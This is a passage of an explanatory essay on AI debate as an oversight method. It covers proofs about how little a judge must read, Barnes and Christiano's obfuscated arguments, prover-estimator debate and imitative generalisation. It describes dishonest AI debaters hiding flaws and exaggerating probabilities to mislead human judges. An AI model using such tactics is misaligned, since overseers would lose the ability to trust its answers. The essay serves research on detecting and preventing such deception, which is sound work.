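They were less sure that perfect play exists in this game. They suspected that it has no equilibrium, because whatever strategies the debaters used, at least one of them would want to switch. Each debater wants its answers to match those of its own copies but to surprise its opponent, which is another copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move. All four players are identical and neither team can plan in secret, so any trick that helps teammates coordinate is also known to the other team. Models trained on such a game might keep changing their strategies without settling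 on honest ones.

### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge could still have an impossible amount of work. If the work grew as the cube of the question's length, a million-bit question would take 10¹⁸ steps. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still rule correctly.

A function f takes a question x of n bits and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Alice argues that f(x) is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1, and both can write as much as they like. The judge can read any bits of the question or the debate, choosing each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest worst-case number of bits the judge must read under rules that always let the honest debater win.

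Any such function can be computed by a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size of the circuit) + 3.

The rules behind the proof are simple.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her values or names one gate. He can name a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or the output gate if Alice has written 1 there.
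3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, which takes log₂(size) bits, and then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes three more. Bob wins if the gate's value is wrong, or if he named the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f(x) is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob will have no error to point to. If f(x) is 1, she loses to a careful opponent. Writing 1 at the output gate concedes the debate, and to write 0 there she has to get some gate wrong, because the correct values give an output of 1. For example, a circuit might have two gates and the inputs 1, 1 and 0. The first gate computes 1 AND 1, and the second combines the result with the third input using OR, so the true output is 1. To get an output of 0, Alice has to claim either that 1 AND 1 is 0 or that 1 OR 0 is 0, and Bob points to the gate where she does so.

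Suppose the circuit has 2³⁰ gates, about a billion. Alice writes one bit for each, which would fill a 134-megabyte file. Bob needs 30 bits to name a gate, because 30 binary digits can distinguish 2³⁰ possibilities. The judge reads those and three more, so at most 33 bits. Doubling the circuit would add one bit to what the judge reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a debate that works down from the output gate one level at a time, much as the code reviewer narrowed the dispute from a function to one of its steps. The judge reads one bit per level plus one bit of the question. This is better for shallow circuits, but if the billion gates were arranged in 1,000 levels, the judge would read up to 1,001 bits. If Alice writes everything out first, Bob can skip the levels and go straight to the error.

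Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a crib sheet of polynomial length. The crib sheet may depend on the question's length but not on its content. O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n, once n is large. Debate can therefore settle exactly the same problems with a judge who reads a logarithmic number of bits as with a polynomial-time judge who has such a crib sheet.

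Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that so little reading is enough by applying the circuit argument to the judge. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out every step of the computation the judge would have used to decide it. Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step. The judge's computation has polynomially many gates, so naming one takes O(log n) bits. For the converse, a judge who reads a × log₂(n) bits can look at no more than about nᵃ different places over all possible debates. A list of polynomial length can therefore record what the judge does in every case, and the debaters can leave out anything the judge would never read.

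If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs to read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. The theorem guarantees only some multiple of this minimum, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 bits are enough for a question of that size, however hard the problem is. If the judge's computation took n³ gates, for example, the bound would be 63 bits, which is still very little.

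A judge who uses randomness can read even less of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge who chooses at random which parts of the debate to read can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits. Drucker made such debates shorter in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. The judge in these systems can also read the whole question, and those bits aren't counted. Debate query complexity does count them, and by that measure randomness barely reduces the number of bits the judge must read.

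### What the proofs assume

In the example with a billion gates, the judge knows how the circuit is wired but learns at most three of its values, and still rules correctly. An overseer can therefore rule correctly without knowing everything the debaters know, provided that the debaters are powerful enough, the honest one can find the error, and the judge is right about the step that gets checked. The results differ in how strict each condition is.

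| Result | Power the debaters need | What the honest debater must find | What the judge must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate reaches PSPACE | Unlimited | A winning reply in every round | One polynomial-time check of the finished debate |
| Cross-examination reaches NEXP | Unlimited | The flaw, and the answers the opponent's copies will give | One small step, or a contradiction between two answers |
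| DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3 | Enough to evaluate the circuit | One wrong gate | One gate |
| O(log n) bits for PSPACE/poly | Unlimited | A winning reply in every round, then one wrong gate | One gate |

The circuit bound requires the least computing power from the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters, but to win this debate, Bob only has to evaluate the circuit himself and compare his values with Alice's. An ordinary computer can do that for a billion gates. The other results require much more computing power, and they may fail for real models because limited computation makes those models vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Newer protocols, including one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), are designed to address this problem.

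Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, points out that debate "reaches" PSPACE only in the sense that its answers are correct when the debaters play optimally. Without that assumption, the judge can trust only what a polynomial-time judge could verify directly, which is NP. A reader of his post went further, arguing that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build debaters that play perfectly on such problems, so proofs about perfect play do not show that real debaters are safe. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know what would happen in the ideal case. That seems a good reason to develop debate further, but it gives a judge no reason to trust a particular ruling.

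Training might also fail to find a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory assumes debaters already know how the judge will rule. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. The paper describes cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although the same debaters would learn them after a few mistakes if they cooperated.

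*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. Barnes and colleagues do tell their judges to assume that one debater is completely honest. They argue that this assumption is harmless if it lets honesty beat every dishonest strategy. Perfect players would then choose to be honest, so it would not matter what the judge does when both debaters lie. But they worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give a model in training no reason to become slightly more honest.

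A classic theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can decide every PSPACE problem by questioning just one debater, who may be lying. However, the method requires rewriting the judge's reasoning as algebra and testing it on inputs that mean nothing in the original problem. This can be done when the judge is a circuit, but not when the judge is a person, because the only way to learn a person's judgements is to ask. With two competing debaters, the proof still works when some of the steps are questions to a person.

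The judge may not need to understand the words in the disputed step. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One debater, Alice, still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who does not know what a functor is can see that its uniqueness follows from what Alice has accepted, and can rule against her. Alice cannot keep moving her objection to another line, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

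Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. Even a judge who never makes a mistake may have more work to do than the number of bits suggests. The judge can check a logic gate by reading three bits. But if the last disputed claim is that a disinfectant dissolves the scale in lead pipes, the judge might read it in five seconds and need a week in a laboratory to find out whether it is true.

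## Arguments with flaws that nobody can locate, and a proposed fix

In debate, Bob beats a false argument by pointing to the step where it goes wrong. But he can know that the conclusion is false and still have no idea which step is wrong. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem when they tested debate on people in 2019. A year later they thought it might be an important limit on both debate and amplification.

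### Physics debates between people

Barnes and colleagues ran physics debates in which human experts stood in for capable models and laypeople acted as judges. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They also wanted dishonest answers to be at a fundamental disadvantage, so a small statistical advantage for honesty would not have been enough.

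In the team's first, less demanding plan, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read the transcripts. The team meant to compare these workers with people who had seen nothing or only one explanation, which might be wrong. The workers tended to rush, but the debates were still unreliable when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters. Dishonest debaters could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one. Some also set up the problem in a misleading way, so that a series of true claims led to the wrong answer.

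The team then imposed a strict structure. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four short claims, then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round. The last round, about a very narrow claim, decides the whole debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. They also added cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what a claim meant halfway through.

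These rules still treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes saw the danger in this when she played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could cite Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

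Barnes and Christiano continued the experiments in 2020 with better rules and more careful judges. They accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them attentive judges who needed the debaters' help.

Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters earned points for uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, the exaggerated figure will look better than the honest one. A debater rewarded for each win would therefore learn to exaggerate, so they used a scoring rule that gives honest probabilities the highest score on average.

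None of this helped with arguments like the one about the pipes. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could produce such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and the only easy way to find the flaw was to look at every step. They called these obfuscated arguments. The conclusion is false and both debaters may know it, but neither can say which step is wrong.

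Honest arguments looked much the same. One had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The debaters disagreed only slightly about individual steps. At most, one gave a step a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

### A number that must have factors

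Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, the hard-to-factor number mentioned earlier. Some fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob has run one of the fast tests, so he knows that some range contains a factor. But to say which one, he would have to make progress on factoring the number, and a widely used kind of encryption depends on that being too hard.

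If Bob guesses, and he and Alice halve the range each time, he has to guess right about 1,024 times in a row to reach the smaller factor. He will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor. The judge will check that number, find that Alice was right about it and rule in her favour. Reading Alice's internal activations doesn't help Bob, because she does not know where the factor is either.

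Bob might do better to present his own argument, which consists of the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that some step of his proof must be wrong, although she cannot say which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, but so will almost any step in Alice's.

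Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could explain that an error in a proof about a test is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is correct. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell the arguments apart. An expert who has solved many problems may sense that an approach will get messy, but that is hard to prove to a layperson.

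Amplification has a similar weakness. A person might split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the resulting tree may look like one that leads to a correct answer. Barnes wrote that people can't always tell the two kinds of tree apart without unpacking them in full.

### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could bring out any answer a model can efficiently find, with only a manageable number of human judgements. The proofs about PSPACE and NEXP had encouraged them. They knew real debaters would not have unlimited computing power, but hoped a model could use its own concepts to work through arguments far too long to write down.

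They concluded that this had been too optimistic. If the debaters can only solve problems in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur). This is the class of problems for which a computer that can toss coins can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. It is like NP with a randomised checker, and complexity theorists expect it to be far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. The proof has to be short enough for the checker to read, so debate would lose most of its theoretical advantage.

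Barnes and Christiano thought that, in practice, the judge can trust a long argument only if the debaters could find its flaws by picking steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps. If a single wrong step can make the conclusion false, Bob has to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 250 steps are wrong, ten random checks will find a wrong one about 94% of the time.

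Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust enough for this. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident about many things they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. The expert's reasons may use concepts the layperson lacks, and an argument without those concepts may be so long that the expert can no longer spot the errors in it.

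### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write down every step, much as in the circuit debate. Bob can find the flaw by going through the steps in order, and the judge checks only the step he names. He can win with a reasonable amount of computation even if Alice has an unlimited amount. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the number of judgements the debate needs doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

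The paper also covers judgements that vary from person to person. In one example, a researcher wants to combine existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

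Alice's figure must be within 1/(600K) of the raters' share, where K measures how much small errors in these predictions can affect the final answer. If K is 2 and every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by at most two points. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Even if K is 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because it takes a huge sample to tell 75% from 75.2%. The number does not grow with the length of the argument, but it is far too large to be practical.

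Writing everything out also requires a lot of work from the models. To defend a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. An argument with 2²⁰ steps might be practical if models can write and read a million steps for each training question, but a colouring of the map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries is too large to write out. The method covers only arguments that a person with enough time could check by reading them in full, so it stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described.

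### Prover-estimator debate

A later protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, revised July 2026), lets the debaters go back to exploring only part of the argument. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong, which she can't do reliably if neither of them can locate the flaw.

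Before the debate starts, the rules fix d, the number of times Alice will split a claim, and ρ (rho), which sets how fragile her argument may be. The debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She splits the claim into q subclaims, whose answers together settle whether the claim is true.
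3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, starting from the probability Bob has just given it.
5. After d splits, Alice says whether Bob's last probability is too low or too high, and human judgement settles the last subclaim.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because he may know that one of two is false without knowing which. If he gave each a 50% chance, he would seem to allow that both might be true. Barnes and Christiano encountered the same problem in 2020.

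Alice gains whatever Bob loses. She first receives a small payment, which is larger if Bob's opening probability favours her answer. After each split, she can win points if Bob has contradicted himself. For example, he might give a claim a 70% chance and then give its subclaims probabilities that make it 90% likely. Her reward in the round numbered k is

reward = s × (m − p) / ρᵏ.

Here p is the probability Bob gave the claim earlier, and s is 1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. To get m, the protocol draws a random set of answers according to Bob's new probabilities and sets m to 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. The average value of m is therefore the claim's probability under Bob's new probabilities. In the last round, m is the human verdict.

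The rounds count down from d to 0, so the stakes rise. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, the opening payment is at most 1/256, and the stakes in the later rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

The rising stakes protect an honest Alice from a Bob who lies. Suppose there is only one split and ρ is 4, so the opening payment is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. If Alice's answer is right, an honest Bob would give it 100%, and she would receive the full 0.0625. If Bob says 70% instead, he saves about 0.019. If he then drops that 30-point doubt when he gets to the subclaims, he contradicts himself and loses 0.3 × 1/4, or 0.075. If he spreads the doubt over the subclaims, and the argument is no more fragile than the rules allow, he must be wrong by at least 7.5 points about one of them. Alice picks that one, and he loses at least 0.075 when the human judges it to be true.

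### One hidden flaw among many subclaims

Now suppose Alice's claim is false. Exactly one of her q subclaims is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob says that the main claim has no chance of being true, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 1/q chance of being the false one. These statements are consistent, so Alice can't win anything by catching a contradiction.

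If q is 10, Bob has given each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one for human judgement and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1. One time in ten she has picked the false subclaim and loses 0.9. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She does no better by hiding the flaw deeper. If she splits her chosen subclaim into ten more in the same way, Bob gives each of those a 99% chance, and her average gain is still zero. Bob has kept her from gaining anything, even though he hasn't found the flaw. Under the older rules he would have had to choose a subclaim himself, and he would have lost nine times out of ten after the first split.

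Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. It is hard to find a bug by reading code, but a reviewer can often say which parts are likely to have bugs and ask for tests. An honest programmer can then supply many overlapping tests, so the evidence is strong even if the reviewer doubts each test a little. A programmer whose code fails in a way nobody can identify cannot show the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable.

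### Knowing the answer, and having a sturdy argument for it

An honest Alice can be sure of doing well only if she knows the answers and her argument is not too fragile. The paper defines both conditions precisely.

𝒜-provability stands for what the model knows. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to Alice, for example all models of a certain size. A way of splitting up a problem is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ if, on at least that share of questions, a single strategy in 𝒜 gives the correct answer to the question, every subclaim and every basic fact at the bottom. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that such an AI "knows" the answer in some sense, because it could solve any of the subproblems if asked. Knowledge here is judged by answers, so a model that reaches the right conclusion but can't answer questions about the steps leading to it does not qualify.

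ρ-stability describes how sturdy the argument is. Take any set of probabilities for the subclaims that gives each wrong answer a chance of at most ε, considered on its own. The errors may be correlated in any way. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the chance of getting the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε.

The paper's example is the claim that most studies show a drug to be effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies favour the drug. The claim fails only if at least 50 of those 200 are wrong, which leaves at most 150 in favour. In the worst case, 50 of the 200 are picked at random and rejected together. Each favourable study then has a one in four chance of being rejected, while the majority is certain to disappear. The chance of a wrong conclusion is four times the chance of an error about any one study, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim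 has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if many studies share the same defect.

Other arguments are much more fragile. If only 50 of 99 studies favour the drug, a single error can overturn the majority, and ρ is 50, as Li and colleagues point out. If a conclusion depends on all q steps, as in most mathematical proofs, ρ is q.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts. The completeness part concerns an honest Alice. If the argument is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, each with probability 1 − γ, then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions she can expect a payoff of at least

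1/ρᵈ⁺¹

however powerful Bob is.

The soundness part concerns an Alice who may lie. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η (eta) is the error Bob allows himself. He needs a circuit whose size grows in proportion to q × 2³𐞥 × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits, and the circuit can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. This part doesn't require a stable argument. If Alice uses a fragile one, Bob can still stop her from profiting by a lie.

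Together, these results mean that Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly if she has to commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his best reply. When Bob's error η is ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, her best strategy answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The conditions on her arguments are strict, however. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, they may fail on at most about four questions in 100,000.

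The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability by conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is false given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each is false on its own. The two can be very different. Suppose two subclaims are true, but Bob says there is a 5% chance that both are false and a 95% chance that both are true. He is five percentage points off about each. But if he learned that one was false, he would be certain that the other was too, so his conditional probability would be off by 100 points. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the revision, found the error and repaired the theorem.

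### What the guarantee costs

In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns as little as 1/256. Bob's error must be much smaller than this, or it will make honesty indistinguishable from lying. To make Alice right more than 95% of the time, ε has to be 0.01, so η can be at most 1/25,600. The bound on Bob's size grows with 1/η², which is about 655 million here, before multiplying by the other factors.

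One more split would divide the honest payoff by four and multiply the 1/η² term by 16. One more subclaim in each split would multiply the bound by more than eight. Large splits are therefore impractical under this bound. If Bob assessed 300 studies at once, 2³𐞥 would be 2⁹⁰⁰. These are upper bounds from a proof, so a trained model might need much less.

The proof doesn't provide a way to find Bob, either. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely, and adjusts his probabilities whenever some test built from Alice's abilities can tell them from the truth. This can happen only a limited number of times, so a Bob of the stated size exists. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure cannot be run. Training would have to find a good Bob some other way, and they suggest updating Bob several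 times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces a strong reply.

Despite these drawbacks, training on stable arguments can take far fewer debates. Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten subclaims, then splits each subclaim the same way twice more, which produces 1,000 basic claims. An opponent who challenged subclaims at random would need on the order of 1,000 debates to catch one hidden flaw. If the argument is stable and ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to get a useful signal.

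### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

Li and colleagues designed a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates the split's fragility, ρ, and Alice loses at once if it is above the limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they continue with that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong.

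If Alice claims that two thirds of the studies favour a drug when there is no majority, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not favourable, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. After three such rounds, his chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1/4³, or one in 64. If they repeat the debate 293 times, he has a 99% chance of catching her at least once. With 99 subclaims in each split, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

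This calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims and accepted 1% of false ones, an honest Alice would lose about three of the 293 debates, and an Alice who hid her lie as well as possible would lose about seven. Telling the two apart reliably would take more debates.

The new protocol works on each question, whereas the theorem about prover-estimator debate concerns averages over many questions. In the new protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while the proof for prover-estimator debate has to tailor Bob to the particular Alice he faces. Li and colleagues expect their version to be much easier to train in practice.

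They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. For example, a claim might depend on all of 1,000 steps, arranged in three levels of ten, with ρ equal to 10 at each level. To rule correctly with 95% probability, Bob and the judge must together look up the right verdict on at least 900 steps. Bob can do most of this by predicting what a person would say, as in doubly-efficient debate, but he can't avoid it by asking clever questions.

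Using a single prover doesn't easily remove the need for robust arguments either. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Li and colleagues describe a version of the protocol that needs no opponent if the answer would stay the same after errors in a small fraction of the human judgements. They show that this robustness is a special case of a limit on ρ. The other version in that paper requires human judgement to have a particular algebraic structure, which seems implausible.

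### Barnes and Pfau on whether the problem is solved

Barnes was impressed by the formal work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she called the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading. The revised paper has the same title, but its abstract describes mitigating the problem.

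Jacob Pfau of the AI Security Institute asked Barnes why she was not surprised. The new protocol stops dishonest arguments from winning, which leaves only completeness as a problem, and he thought this should be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. He could understand her reaction if she had already seen the problem that way. He also wondered whether she doubted that the small Bob in the proof was relevant in practice.

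Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. The difficulty in 2020 was to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. Anyone can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post. The exchange predates the theorem's correction, but her objection applies equally to the corrected version.

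A calculation supports her. If the rules set ρ at 4 for the earlier honest argument with 1,000 steps, Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that one unknown step is wrong. When the debate reaches a single step, he gives it a 99.9% chance of being true. His estimate is off by only 0.001, so Alice earns just that much. A liar whose argument looked the same would earn about zero, so the protocol barely separates the true argument from the false one. It rejects both, since an honest Alice with a stable argument would earn at least 0.0039.

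Barnes and Christiano also anticipated in 2020 that a judge could trust arguments that would fail only if they had many flaws. Prover-estimator debate makes this idea precise and shows that an opponent with limited computing power can hold arguments to that standard. This is an advance for safety because training would no longer reward Alice for hiding a flaw from both debaters. It helps much less with learning everything a model knows.

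Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because most things a model knows have a short and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is that a better protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would have spotted any flaw, the way mathematicians can understand a proof that a primality test works. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because Bob has no such understanding in its setting.

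Pfau also wanted to find out how often stable arguments exist. He proposed debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof but the judge would not, so the debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such debates.

### True claims with only fragile arguments

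Independent evidence is the best-understood source of stability. Suppose three measurements all support a claim, and the claim is true if at least two of them are right. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the conclusion has a 2.8% chance of being wrong. If the measurements can fail together, the chance could be as high as 15%. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the original definition of stability, enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But they were unsure whether human judges could tell when evidence was independent.

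Some questions are fragile by nature. One reader's example is whether the largest person in the world is a man. The answer may be yes if a randomly chosen man is slightly more likely than not to be larger than a randomly chosen woman, but a tiny change in that estimate could reverse it. Mathematical proofs are fragile too, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. This would work less well for fragile arguments that aren't mathematical.

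Many safety claims are fragile even though they aren't mathematical. Suppose the water utility has 10,000 streets, and the model claims that none of them still has lead pipes. If it argues street by street, one wrong record makes the claim false, so ρ is 10,000. The claim that fewer than 5% of streets have lead pipes is much less fragile. If no street has them, 500 records would have to be wrong before that claim failed, so ρ is only 20. But the utility needs the claim about every street if the new disinfectant would poison people on any street with lead pipes. A reviewer who wants to know that a program has no security holes has the same problem.

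The model might have a better argument, such as one based on several independent surveys that each found no lead. But if the street records are its only evidence, it could answer correctly about every street and still have no argument that would succeed in prover-estimator debate. The utility would then have to check nearly every record, or have a model do it, before it could rely on the model's answers.

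## Knowledge that comes without an argument

The utility can check the street records, however long that takes, but a model may also know things that nobody could set out as an argument. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step, as in logic and computation, and learning from data and generalising to new cases, as people do when they recognise a face. Debate and decomposition suit step-by-step reasoning, because a person can judge the steps one at a time.

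A hypothetical radiologist has read 50,000 chest scans and learned how the patients fared. When she calls a faint shadow cancer, biopsies confirm it 95 times in 100. If someone asks for her reasons, she can only say that it looks like the bad ones. In a debate, her opponent could ask which feature she relies on. Any feature she named, such as a ragged edge, would also appear in many harmless shadows. Her judgment rests on thousands of comparisons that she has forgotten and never put into words. Barnes and Christiano noted that experts may trust a concept because of experience and an intuitive sense of how to use it, without any argument from simpler principles.

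The hospital can rely on her intuitions where checks have confirmed them, as with Ramanujan's. But her record is a poor guide if the hospital buys a different scanner, or asks her which patients would do better without treatment. Barnes and Christiano thought that for decisions debate cannot verify, overseers might need grounds to trust what a model has learned from its data, instead of checking each answer.

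### Writing down what the data teach

One way to get such grounds is to turn what a model could learn from data into text that people can read and use. Christiano proposed this in *Learning the prior* (2020). Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using an example about dog photos. People who don't know dog breeds want to label photos by breed, and they have a set of labelled photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network trained on these might learn that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky, and then mislabel huskies on grass. A person would find that rule silly, and imitative generalisation uses this judgement.

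The method searches for a text, Z, that gives the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how probable a person finds the text Z before seeing any data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person gives to the correct label y for a photo x, assuming the text is true. The sum runs over all the labelled photos.

Suppose there are 100 photos and two candidate texts. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and a person gives it a prior probability of one in a thousand. The other is the rule about white pixels, with a prior of one in a million. If a reader of either text would give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every photo, the log probabilities of the labels sum to −10.5 for both. Adding the logarithm of the prior gives −17.4 for the description and −24.4 for the pixel rule, so the description scores higher. But if readers of the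 pixel rule gave the correct labels a probability of 0.98, its total would be −15.8 and it would score higher. The person's judgement decides the choice only when the texts predict about equally well.

Nobody has to study the whole data set. People judge how plausible a text is, or what it implies about a single photo, and models learn to imitate both judgements so that the search can try many texts. People then use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photos, and a model learns to label the rest the same way. People do the generalising from snow to grass, so the model only has to label more photos from the same pool. One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that this last model could give a catastrophic answer so rarely that training would probably never reveal it. Christiano agreed that the method ensures only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

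A bigger difficulty is that the radiologist's knowledge may not fit into a text. Barnes thought it was probably much harder to explain dog breeds in words than to teach them with pictures, and that a text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. She was even less sure how to help people follow instructions about protein folding. Christiano considered texts of trillions of words, which a second model would produce piece by piece on request. People would consult them through debate or amplification.

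*Imitative Generalisation* also considers replacing the text with a neural network annotated with notes about its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person could then use the network's ear detector without knowing how it works. However, the network would predict the labelled photos just as well if a note wrongly called its snow detector a husky detector. The person would have to notice that this part responds to snow and not to ears, tail or coat.

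Christiano later came to expect that Z would need to be about as large as the network it replaces and look a lot like the network's weights. He worried that the proposal might only restate the original problem. To make it work, researchers would have to show that people can use such an object and that finding it is nearly as easy as training an ordinary model. If the text left out one of the radiologist's cues, predictions made from it would be worse than an ordinary model's, and a comparison might reveal the gap. But a wrong note on part of the network could go unnoticed, because it would not make the predictions on the labelled data any worse.

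### The guarded diamond

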